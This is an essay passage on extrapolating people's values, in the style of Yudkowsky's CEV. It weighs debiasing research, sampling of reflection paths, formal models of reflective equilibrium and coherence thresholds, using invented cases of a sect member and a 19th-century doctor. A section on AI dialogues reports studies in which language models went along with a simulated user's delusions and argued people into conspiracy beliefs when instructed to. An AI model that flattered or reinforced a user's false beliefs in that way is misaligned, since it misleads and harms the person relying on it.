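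Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested whether correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Their five experiments involved more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including the kinds of polarized issue where backfire seemed most likely. No correction backfired. Corrections had a significant effect in the right direction on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives, according to figures quoted in Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier draft had found backfire on one of 36 issues, Iraq's weapons.

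*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) also found no backlash in three survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, even under conditions that theory suggested would favor it. A later list of errata corrects eight errors in the published article, including three participant counts, but confirms that people's views moved in the direction of the information in all three experiments.

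Few people, then, react to a single correction as Mara does. But a mistaken belief can become more entrenched even when no correction backfires. In the log-odds example, Mara gave contrary evidence half its proper weight but still moved the right way each time she met some, so she would look responsive in these experiments. Wood and Porter tested corrections, but a person who gains full knowledge of a subject also meets a lot of evidence that seems to support her view.

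### Polarization without bias

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions, provided they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. So if mixed evidence does drive two people apart, it doesn't follow that either of them is reasoning badly.

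To see how this works, suppose that Mara and her cousin both think it equally likely that the founder is a prophet or an ordinary man. They also agree on how likely critics are to attack him in each case, which depends on whether the critics are honest or hostile:

| | Chance of an attack if he is a prophet | Chance of an attack if he is an ordinary man |
|---|---|---|
| Honest critics | 20% | 80% |
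| Hostile critics | 90% | 60% |

Mara is 90 per cent sure that the critics are hostile, and her cousin is 90 per cent sure that they are honest. Then the critics attack. Mara had put the chance of an attack at 83 per cent if the founder is a prophet (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 62 per cent if he is not, so her confidence in him rises from 50 to about 57 per cent. Her cousin had put the chances at 27 and 78 per cent, so his confidence falls from 50 to about 26 per cent. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The attack also raises Mara's confidence that the critics are hostile from 90 to 93 per cent, because hostile critics attack more often.

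Debiasing cannot help here, because Mara has no bias to remove. She needs to know more about the critics. If she and her cousin both learned that the critics were honest, both would drop to 20 per cent, whatever they had thought before. A procedure might therefore do better to begin with evidence about sources, such as how accurate the critics have been on subjects unrelated to the founder. A strict rule of debiasing first would introduce this evidence too late, because it counts as knowledge.

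The views of Jonas and his colleagues could diverge in the same way. Each side thinks the other has a motive to deny the truth, so each takes the other's objections as further evidence for its own view. A designer who treated growing disagreement as proof of bias couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which side to correct.

### Training people to weigh evidence fairly

Asking people to overcome a bias seems to do little. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies for and against the claim that it deters murder. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no noticeable difference. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants judged the two sides' studies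 much more evenly.

The second instruction suits value extrapolation because it does not tell anyone what to conclude. But it has the same weakness as showing Mara the evidence with the names removed, since she can insist that the two cases really differ.

Asking people to think of too many alternatives can strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been bound to happen. They asked people to list ways a historical conflict could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than those who had to list two. Thinking of ten alternatives is hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. If Mara has to think of twenty reasons to doubt the founder and gives up after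 three, she may conclude that there are only three. Giving her the other seventeen would avoid the difficulty, but those reasons would then come from an outsider.

Practice with feedback reduces bias more than advice does. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a single training session, either a video or a computer game in which players made judgements and learned where they had gone wrong. The training covered several biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The games reduced bias scores by about a third immediately and by about a quarter two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about a fifth.

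People might do well on a test straight after a lesson on bias, then forget the lesson at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) checked this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students worked on the case as part of a course and were not told that it was connected to the training. Those trained before the case were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that the evidence seemed at first to confirm. The problem was realistic, but the students had no reason to want one answer more than the other, so the study does not show whether training helps people who want a particular belief to be true.

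Another approach is to change how the evidence is presented, not the person evaluating it. Yu and Opfer showed the handgun figures as shaded lines of equal length, so that people could compare proportions by eye. Participants were 75 per cent more accurate than with the table, whether the data supported or contradicted their politics. Some apparent prejudice may therefore be difficulty with fractions. A clearer display favors no side, so Mara's teachers and Jonas's colleagues could both accept it, but it only works for numerical evidence.

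In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky argues that teaching people about biases can harm their reasoning, because they may use the knowledge selectively to dismiss claims they dislike. He told his mother that experts who claim 99 per cent confidence are right only about 70 per cent of the time, and added that she should apply the same skepticism to herself. She replied that she was going to use it all the time. Another acquaintance who learned this fact said that experts could not be trusted, then made an elaborate forecast of his own. Yudkowsky now tries not to mention overconfidence until he has explained this selective use. He cites a study by Taber and Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to such bias.

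Yudkowsky's stories are anecdotes, and the numeracy replications suggest that the general pattern is weaker than he feared. But Mara's teachers have already given her one all-purpose reason to dismiss outsiders, and a lesson on bias could give her another. If a designer does teach her about biases, Yudkowsky's experience suggests starting with the ones she would least like to find in herself.

All of this concerns judgements of fact or practical decisions. The most relevant evidence on moral judgement is discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave academic philosophers moral dilemmas, including versions of the runaway trolley problem, in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as it affected other academics'. The effect persisted when the researchers urged them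 to reflect carefully before answering, and among philosophers who considered themselves experts on those problems. These philosophers had a good deal of training and time to reflect, and neither seems to have protected them from the order effect, though an idealized self may have much more of both.

### Dialogues tailored to the believer

Those philosophers were reflecting alone, which may matter. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has argued from psychological research that reflection does not reliably lead people to the truth, but Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that Kornblith's argument applies only to solitary reflection. Someone who gives reasons to another person also has to face that person's objections. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith has not shown reflection to be unreliable overall, not that facing objections makes it reliable. Experiments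 with AI systems have since produced some relevant evidence, because an AI can answer each believer's own reasons.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Each participant then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers had told to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that low two months later. It also fell among people who were strongly committed to their theory.

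Many of these people shifted their views after hearing facts that addressed their own reasons, without being debiased first. This is probably the best evidence for putting knowledge before debiasing, and it suggests that believers often resist general counterarguments because those arguments don't address what convinced them. Mara may have heard many outsiders call the founder a fraud without any of them explaining the prophecy that her mother saw come true.

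The dialogues did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. This does not show that Jonas would be protected, because the model could tell real conspiracies from false ones thanks to historians who had already settled the matter. A model trained on the medical literature of the 1840s would also have answered Jonas's reasons with facts, drawn from the theory that bad air causes disease.

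In later work, Boissin and colleagues (2025) report that the dialogues reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when participants think they are talking to a person, so the effect does not depend on people's respect for machines. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered belief when it argued against the theories. It became much less able to promote them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. True claims therefore have some advantage in these conversations, but only when the model is held to accurate information.

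A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without being told to. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight language models in scripted conversations with a simulated user who gradually became delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusion instead of challenging it, especially when the user expressed it indirectly. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show how often real people come to harm, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Still, the results show a risk for any procedure that extrapolates Mara's values by talking to her. If the system learns to say what she finds convincing or pleasant, it may reinforce what the sect taught her. She might then approve the outcome because of that reinforcement, which is a problem for endorsement tests.

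### From a short experiment to a long extrapolation

For most people and most factual mistakes, these experiments support giving good information without debiasing first. Corrections usually help, and tailored ones help more. Debiasing first is easier to justify for beliefs central to a person's life, where even skilled reasoners keep leaning towards the answer they want. But none of the experiments described here directly compared debiasing people before informing them with debiasing them afterwards. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and more informative for value extrapolation than another test of whether bias exists.

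Partial debiasing might also be too little for a long extrapolation. Bias scores do not translate directly into the fraction of its proper weight that Mara gives to contrary evidence, but suppose they did, and that she starts at a half. Removing a third of her bias would raise the fraction to two-thirds, exactly the tipping point in the log-odds example. Two months later, with the reduction down from a third to a quarter, she would be just below that point, and a hundred further items would make her surer of the founder. A treatment that clearly works in the laboratory could therefore slow her drift in the wrong direction without stopping it.

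A single measured effect is also weak evidence of what repeating the procedure would do. Suppose a dialogue lowers someone's confidence in a belief from 80 to 64 per cent. If each later dialogue also removed a fifth of the remaining confidence, it would be below 9 per cent after ten dialogues. If the first dialogue had already covered every argument that could persuade that person, it would still be 64 per cent. The experiment is consistent with both predictions, and the result of an extrapolation equivalent to decades of thought depends on which is right.

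Extrapolation also depends on changes that these experiments barely examined. The experiments mostly measured beliefs about facts, while Mara's extrapolation has to settle whether she would still value faithfulness. The participants stayed much the same people, and researchers followed them for months at most, whereas Yudkowsky's Fred might not recognize the man he becomes. Laboratory results seem a reasonable guide to the first steps of an extrapolation, when the person is still similar to the people psychologists have studied, but I would not rely on them for the last steps.

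These experiments may be more useful for detecting bias. Kahan and colleagues could measure bias without knowing whether gun bans work, because reading their table correctly took only arithmetic. A procedure could test Mara the same way at intervals, by showing her invented figures about the founder's predictions and comparing how well she reads them when they favor him and when they don't. If the gap grew as she learned more, that would be a reason to stop and restart from an earlier version of her. Mara's teachers would get the same result as anyone else if they marked the test, and so would Jonas's colleagues if they gave him one about handwashing. But the test would miss Mara's error if she read every table correctly and had learned the wrong things about whom to trust.

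## Sampling many paths of reflection

Who Mara comes to trust may depend on who she meets first and her mood at the time. A single extrapolation cannot show this, because it follows only one path of reflection. The sampling proposal is to run the extrapolation many times from the same original Mara, or to predict the results of doing so, while varying the order of the facts and arguments, her moods and her companions. This gives a distribution of endpoints. If she leaves the sect on 600 of 1,000 paths and stays on 400, someone who had run only one path could have mistaken an accident for her considered view.

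Yudkowsky describes CEV in a similar way, writing that the system extrapolates "a spread-out range of possibilities, not the answer". He adds that quantum uncertainty may leave no definite answer even in principle. An extrapolation might find, for example, that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Once Fred the hunter-gatherer could write an AI, he would probably write different ones in different branches of quantum history. The essay does not say how to choose the possibilities or how much weight to give each.

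### Why the paths might diverge

A person can encounter ten facts and arguments in 3,628,800 different orders, and their moods and companions can vary too. Many of these orders will lead to the same conclusions, but an early event may change how a person responds to everything that follows. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essays about metaethics, a reader named Marcello saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent, since a person's mood on hearing an argument could affect which arguments they came to trust.

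Suppose Mara hears her first outsider on the evening after a quarrel with her teacher. She is in a mood to listen and finds him sensible, so she gives the next outsider a fairer hearing. If she had heard him a day earlier, she would have dismissed him and thought a little less of the next one. Over forty years, these two versions of Mara could develop very different views without either making an obvious mistake.

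Carlsmith doubts that full information would make the paths converge, even though every version of Mara would eventually hear every argument. People who learn the same things in a different order may end up valuing different things. If facts cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, then someone who knows all of them still has to settle the conflicts between her desires, and there may be several ways to do so. Expertise may not prevent order effects either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas swayed even the philosophers they tested.

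A person's wish to become better could spread the paths apart or bring them together. Yudkowsky notes that someone unsure what kind of person to be may carry that doubt into hundreds or millions of other decisions. He also imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

People who have discussed CEV online disagree about how far the paths would spread. One critic expects them to scatter before the extrapolation makes useful progress, because so much depends on the order in which people learn things, how fully they absorb them and what they associate with them, though the critic accepts that a few areas of agreement would survive. A more hopeful commenter guesses that the extrapolation would be fairly stable for someone twice as clever who thought for ten times as long, and that separate endpoints would appear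 only with far greater resources. If the second view is right, a designer could sample at several depths and stop where the paths begin to separate. Early agreement could be misleading, though, since paths with the same starting point agree at first simply because they haven't moved far from it.

Some defenders of CEV accept that paths of reflection diverge and would be content to follow one honest path chosen at random, since they think nearly any of them would lead to a much better world than this one. That seems a reasonable bet for someone whose paths are mostly sound, but whether it is reasonable for Mara depends on how many of her paths lead out of the sect.

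### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

A computer can repeat a simplified process of reflection many times, whereas nobody can relive their own life. Philosophers have done this for reflective equilibrium, a method of reasoning that John Rawls named. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart explain in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), a person starts with some judgements and tries to capture them in a few principles. Where the two conflict, the person keeps adjusting one or the other until they fit.

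Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a procedure that a computer can follow. A simulated thinker accepts or rejects sentences from a small pool, with fixed logical links between them. The accepted sentences are its judgements, C, and it also has a theory, T, made up of principles from the same pool. The program scores each combination, taking account of the thinker's initial judgements, C₀:

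Z = αA · account(C, T) + αS · systematicity(T) + αF · faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how well the theory fits the judgements. Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles that imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of the initial judgements are kept. The three weights add up to 1. The program finds the best-scoring theory for the current judgements, then the best-scoring judgements for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. It breaks ties at random.

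Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with bare symbols, but one of their examples is easier to follow with invented content. Mara starts with five judgements. She thinks she should give her house to the sect, raise her children in it, study the founder's writings, let her children leave once they are grown, and hear outsiders out. She can choose between two principles:

- "Obedience comes first" implies giving the house, raising the children in the sect and studying the writings, but also forbidding the grown children to leave.
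- "People should judge for themselves" implies studying the writings, letting the grown children leave and hearing outsiders out, but also not raising the children in the sect.

Each principle explains three of Mara's judgements and contradicts one. The model has two equally good endpoints from this starting point, and random tie-breaks decide whether she ends up obedient or independent. Repeated runs could reach both endpoints, and a designer could then see that the result is arbitrary.

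Now suppose she starts out believing that her grown children must stay, and keeps her other four judgements. The model then has one best endpoint, obedience, and on the way to it she drops her view that she should hear outsiders out. Repeating the run would not find the alternative, because a single judgement at the start has removed the disagreement that sampling would have detected.

Beisbart and colleagues also tried 500 random starting points in this example. In 95 per cent of the runs, the process ended in a state with the best possible score, and in three-quarters of those the theory implied exactly the thinker's judgements. When they varied the three weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These figures measure how often the process finds a good endpoint, not how often different runs agree.

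In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the same model to measure agreement. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points, for 26,000 starts in total. From 13,621 of these, the process reached at least one endpoint that had the best possible score and an exact match between theory and judgements. About 77 per cent of those starts (10,440) led to only one such endpoint, however ties were broken. Agreement between the two starts in a set was much rarer. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each start led to a single endpoint, only 648 (27 per cent) reached the same one.

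In this model, the endpoint depended more on the simulated thinker's starting point than on the route it took. This weakens the case for the sampling proposal, which varies the route but keeps the starting point fixed. But the model gives the route little chance to matter. Ties are its only source of path dependence, and it doesn't include moods, companions or arguments that arrive one after another. The comparison also excludes nearly half the starting points because they never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel thinks realistic cases, which can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, might produce many more endpoints.

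Reflection brought different starting positions closer together. Only 7 per cent of the paired starting positions were logically compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the paired endpoints. But 17 per cent of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible. In other runs, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions in each of 30 sets of links. In a typical set, 870 starts reached full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different endpoints. Even so, for every sentence in every set, some start led to accepting it and another led to rejecting it.

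Other work suggests treating these percentages as illustrations, not as estimates for human beings. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though each member reached one. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compares several versions of the model that Beisbart and colleagues built and finds that results depend crucially on details such as the number of sentences and the weights.

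Language models would allow a richer test, since they can respond to arguments in ordinary prose. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) already applies reflective equilibrium to how developers align these models with human values. A researcher could give many copies of one model the same starting judgements and the same arguments in different orders, then count how many different endpoints they reach. This would show how much the order affects that model, but the effect on a person may differ. The copies would also share whatever errors the model learned in training.

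### Errors that every path shares

When Mara always gives contrary evidence half its weight, the order of the evidence makes no difference, so all her paths can lead to the same false belief. An invented example shows when sampling would reveal a problem. Mara starts at three to one in the founder's favor and meets ten items of evidence, seven against him and three for. Each item should halve or double her odds, but one she gives half weight changes them by a factor of only √2. "Disbelief" here means she ends below even odds.

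| How Mara weighs the items | Orders that end in disbelief | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly | All 3,628,800 | About 5 to 1 against him in every order |
| Half weight to items against the founder | None | About 2 to 1 for him in every order |
| Half weight to items against whatever she currently believes | 574,560 (16 per cent) | Different in different orders |

If Mara discounts whatever goes against her current belief, an early run of evidence against the founder can turn her against him, and she then discounts the evidence in his favor. A designer who sampled her paths would see them split and know that her conclusion depended on luck. But if she only ever discounts evidence against the founder, her paths agree as much as a fair reasoner's would, and the designer cannot tell her fixed bias from good judgement by looking at the distribution alone.

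Real paths would vary for other reasons, so suppose that Mara keeps her belief on 950 of 1,000. The standard error, which measures how far the sampled share is likely to be from the true one, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 paths it would be about 0.07 points. The designer would then know very precisely how often Mara's reflection preserves her belief, but would have learned nothing new about whether the belief is true. Sampling more paths averages out chance differences between them, but it doesn't remove an error that they share.

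Jonas might also keep his belief in handwashing on 950 of 1,000 paths. A designer who followed the majority would leave both Mara and Jonas as they are, while one who followed the minority would free Mara but also override Jonas's belief.

The 50 paths that end differently could still be useful. Perhaps on most of them Mara checks the critics' record on unrelated subjects before she hears what they think of the founder. The designer would then know which event changes the outcome and could examine it. On Jonas's 50 paths, the common event might be an early lecture by a charming professor. Comparing paths this way shows what a person's conclusion depends on, but someone still has to judge whether that event was a good reason to change it.

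A sample can also miss the rare paths that free Mara from her error. If one path in a thousand does so, a random sample of 1,000 paths has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The designer would need to sample about 3,000 paths to be 95 per cent sure of finding one.

Paths of reflection could all converge on an error even from a sound starting point. Carlsmith raises the possibility that one idea takes over every version of a person on the way to becoming fully informed, whatever they do to avoid it, and is still in some sense wrong.

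The system's own predictions could introduce another error shared by all the paths. Simulating a thousand of Mara's lives in full detail might create a thousand people, some of whom would spend their lives in sects. Yudkowsky discusses the danger that a sufficiently detailed simulation becomes a person, and worries that ruling out such simulations could systematically bias the extrapolation. If the system instead used a simplified model of Mara, any flaw in the model would carry over to every path. Differences between the predictions of independently built models might reveal some of these flaws, but running one model more times would not.

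The designer has to vary the starting point to look for errors in it. A procedure could reverse the original person's beliefs one at a time and record which reversals change the outcome, so nobody would have to decide which beliefs are suspicious. In the example with the two principles, changing one judgement about grown children was enough to produce a second endpoint. Reversing Mara's belief in the founder's gift might change most of what she ends up valuing, but reversing Jonas's belief about handwashing might change his values just as much. The test would find the beliefs that matter most to a person's values, whether those beliefs are true or false.

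### Which paths to include

A designer who wants to sample paths at random first has to decide how likely each one should be. Even if the designer gives every order the same weight, the result depends on how they divide up the material. Suppose Mara will read nine pamphlets by her teachers and one long book by a former member. In a random order, she starts with a pamphlet nine times in ten. If the designer binds the pamphlets into one volume, she starts with her teachers' work only half the time, although she reads the same words.

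Another option is to weight each path by its likelihood. This fits Yudkowsky's interest in what people would predictably want, and it seems sensible for someone who already meets a wide variety of people. But left to herself, Mara would probably go on living among other members of the sect, so most of the weight would go to paths on which she reflects there. The weighting would then treat the restrictions on her life as evidence of what she values.

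The designer also has to decide whether some experiences should count. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. He also imagines a machine that produces such bliss that its users come to see time in it as the highest good. A person who might have called this addiction beforehand would say afterwards that they had discovered something. A path of reflection that leads through a cult can end the same way. If the idealized self is supposed to have full information, the designer needs a reason to leave out what a person would learn from the novel, the machine or the cult.

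A designer who excludes no paths of reflection avoids having to justify exclusions, but the sample would then include brainwashing and blows to the head. Carlsmith points out that enough rewiring could give a person almost any values. Some path would therefore lead to nearly every outcome, and the answer would depend almost entirely on how much weight the designer gave each path, which still requires judging them.

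The designer could instead exclude the paths that the original person would exclude. This is close to CEV's requirement that the system extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. Yudkowsky adds that extrapolated humanity may judge some social influences not worth following, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. Most people would probably refuse paths through a cult or a head injury, and many would refuse the bliss machine. But Mara would refuse paths on which she listens to former members. If all 50 of her dissenting paths depend on former members, removing them leaves 950 paths that agree completely. Her error would then have raised agreement from 95 to 100 per cent, which would look like stronger evidence of what she really wants.

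Removing the names might help here, as it might with evidence. The procedure could ask Mara whether to trust a path on which an unnamed group forbids its members to speak to anyone who has left. If she says no, her own answer excludes much of the life she would otherwise lead in the sect. But the years she has already spent there still shape how she reflects on every remaining path.

If designers remove the paths they distrust, they eliminate the cults and bliss machines, and Mara has a better chance. But the professors who opposed Jonas would have removed the paths on which he studies contagion, and they would have felt just as responsible. A designer could try to avoid this by judging the method of persuasion and ignoring the doctrine. Carlsmith considers a rule that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever the message. A sect that keeps recruits exhausted and isolated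 could probably get them to believe many different things, so the rule would catch it without anyone having to decide whether its founder is a prophet. Mara's teachers could apply the same rule to outsiders.

However, the rule is both too broad and too narrow. It would exclude people's attachment to their home town or family, since they would have loved a different town or family if they had grown up with it. It would also let the egoist novel through, because people are persuaded by what the novel says. A designer who wants to keep family love and exclude the novel has to add a judgement about which values are worth having.

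A designer could also cheat by trying many rules and keeping the one with the most pleasing result, which amounts to choosing the result. Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering when programmers do it with whole extrapolation procedures. He would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), but thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be four bits. The same limit could apply to rules about paths if designers had to publish each rule before they saw any results. That would restrain a designer who wanted a particular answer, but it would not help if the first rule already contained an honest mistake.

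## Thresholds on convergence and coherence

A sample of Mara's reflection paths shows how often she ends up devout, but doesn't settle what to do about it. CEV acts only where one person's paths converge enough and different people's values cohere enough. Convergence is high if, for example, Mara stays devout on 950 of 1,000 paths. A threshold sets how much is enough. Yudkowsky proposed rules for this in 2004, using three measures that he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

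### Spread, muddle and distance

Spread is unpredictability about whether a person would end up having a wish, whether because of chance, missing information or a calculation too long to run. Muddle is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, someone would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't, so nothing anyone does will satisfy him.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the original person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, not merely outrageous.

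Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should stay at short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating each other's volition and like to meddle. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky holds a superintelligence to a different standard. He thinks a genie would not have helped Fred if it warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it because he told it to stop arguing.

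Mara's entrenched wish to serve the founder does well on all three measures. It has little spread, because she keeps it on nearly every path. Its distance is short, because the original Mara would readily agree with it. It has little muddle, because she would not be indignant at an empty box, unlike the adamant Fred, whom Yudkowsky counts as muddled.

Mara reaches the wish to leave the sect on only 50 paths, and the original Mara would need years of argument to understand it. The rules would therefore discount her corrected wish more heavily than her mistaken one. They measure how reliably a system can tell what someone would want, and a person can make the same mistake on many paths.

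### Why a "no" counts for more than a "yes"

When the system combines different people's wishes, coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they support the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky says a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10 per cent.

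He gives no formula, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that in every hundred people, 60 hold a preference at 0.3 of full strength, and the system halves that strength for muddle. Their total is 60 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9. Ten others oppose it at full strength and without muddle, so their total is 10 and they prevail. If the system reduced the majority's strength by only a third, the majority's total would be 12 and it would win.

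Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. A designer could arrange this by counting opposition double, in which case even a total of 12 would lose to the ten opponents. The argument for this imbalance is that wrongly acting is worse than wrongly holding back. People can often still get what they wanted by their own efforts if the system wrongly holds back, but if it wrongly acts, a superintelligence has changed their lives based on a wish they did not share.

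An action also needs more agreement the more of the future it closes off, so ruling out a narrow range of futures takes little agreement, while steering humanity into a narrow range takes a lot. Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

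This rule could help Mara without anyone judging her sect's founder. Suppose she is about to sign away her house, and on 50 of the 1,000 paths she leaves the sect and bitterly regrets signing. That is too few to justify taking her out of the sect, but it might be enough to justify delaying the signature.

Her devout future selves might also warn that her children must never speak to outsiders, or they will be lost. Although phrased as a "no", this warning would steer the children into a narrow future, because it excludes most of the lives they could lead. Under Yudkowsky's rule, it should therefore need much stronger agreement than delaying a signature, which excludes almost nothing. To apply the rule, someone has to measure how wide a range of futures is, and the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities, as with the pamphlets and the book.

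### Stopping instead of guessing

Yudkowsky uses "chaos" to mean spread and muddle together. When there is too much chaos, the system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way rather than guessing. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. If the system produced an answer anyway, people could not tell a real wish from an artifact of the method.

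Yudkowsky accepted that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response to the proposal, argued that this was the likely result, because the system predicts a range of possible futures and one collective wish may not hold across all of them. It therefore expected the theory to have no real effect. Yudkowsky was more hopeful, partly because many disagreements rest on errors of fact that more knowledge would remove. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up.

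Stopping protects people from a confused answer but not from a confident mistake. If everyone were as entrenched as Mara in the same belief, there would be very little chaos and the system would go ahead.

The same essay then gives the rules about coherence and influence a lesser role. Yudkowsky realized that he had been describing both a procedure for finding out what humanity wants and a pleasant world to live in afterwards. Such a world might well require broad agreement for each change. But if the starting procedure required it too, humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt, because even dropping the requirement would take broad agreement. He therefore suggested that a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure completely. The coherence rules could stay in the starting procedure only if they did not make better rules too hard to adopt.

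The protection is therefore weakest for the most important decision, whether to change the procedure itself. Yudkowsky does not say how strong a majority would be enough. He imagines humanity splitting into two coherent groups of 80 and 20 per cent, and admits that the larger might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He would not add a rule against this, because the rule might also block something better than he can foresee. Without one, an entrenched majority could remove whatever might later have corrected it, but if he had kept the stricter rules, an entrenched minority could have blocked improvements indefinitely.

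### Searching for agreement

If one definition of what people "want" produces no agreement, another might. Yudkowsky would let a higher-level rule try more than one plausible definition, but only within limits:

- It looks for coherence and nothing else.
- It searches a small set of definitions.
- It accepts one that is good enough instead of looking for the most coherent.
- It does not use a definition that forces people's wishes to agree.
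- A person, the Last Judge, checks that the answer makes sense.

In his example, the system extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes cohere without conflicting with long-distance vetoes. If that fails, it tries one other order of evaluation. If that fails too, it gives up.

Looking only for coherence stops designers from choosing a definition because they like its results. The limits on searching also guard against accidental agreement. If each faulty definition has a 5 per cent chance of producing agreement by accident, someone who tries three independent ones has a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The chance rises to 56 per cent with sixteen and over 99 per cent with a hundred. A designer who kept the most coherent result would tend to select the fault that was best at making people agree, such as simulating everyone with the same teacher.

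Even Yudkowsky's example allows more searching than it seems to, because "how far to extrapolate" can take many values. Ten distances and two orders of evaluation would make twenty combinations, or about 4.3 bits of choice, where one bit is a single yes-or-no decision. Neighboring distances would give similar results, so there are fewer than twenty independent chances of a false agreement, but probably more than two.

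The limit of about three tries, or 1.6 bits, applies to the programmers. They may switch off an extrapolation they dislike and start again with a different plan, but they may not steer one that is running. Yudkowsky writes "at least three tries", but adds that programmers who need more than three are incompetent even if they save humanity. He thinks a single failure should make them rethink their whole strategy.

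The number of tries leaves out some of what changes between them. If extrapolating actual people fails, his suggestions include extrapolating an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. A designer would have to define altruism or niceness, so the second attempt would depend on a judgment that the first was meant to avoid.

### What agreement proves

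Suppose a designer thinks it equally likely that a procedure is sound and that a shared bias distorts it. The designer runs it, and people's extrapolated values agree. By Bayes' rule, what the designer should conclude depends on how likely this agreement was in each case:

| Chance of agreement if the procedure is sound | Chance of agreement if a bias distorts it | Confidence that it is sound, after agreement |
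|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the designer has learned nothing. In the last row, bias would rarely have produced agreement, so agreement is good evidence that the procedure is sound.

Agreement within Mara's sect belongs in the first row. The members had the same teachers, so they would agree about the founder whether or not he was a prophet. Asking more members doesn't help. Suppose each member, judging independently, would be right about him 60 per cent of the time. If ten members judge independently and all conclude that he is a prophet, even odds become about 58 to one in his favor. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the odds become 1.5 to one.

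Agreement would be much stronger evidence if it came from people with different sources of error. If former members, followers of rival prophets and people who had never heard of the sect all came to believe in the founder, that would be hard to explain unless he had some gift. A threshold could therefore depend on the variety of the people who agree as well as their number. CEV includes everyone alive, which helps. But it also has people grow up farther together, and the more they influence one another, the more errors they may share. That influence could bring their wishes into agreement while making the agreement weaker evidence.

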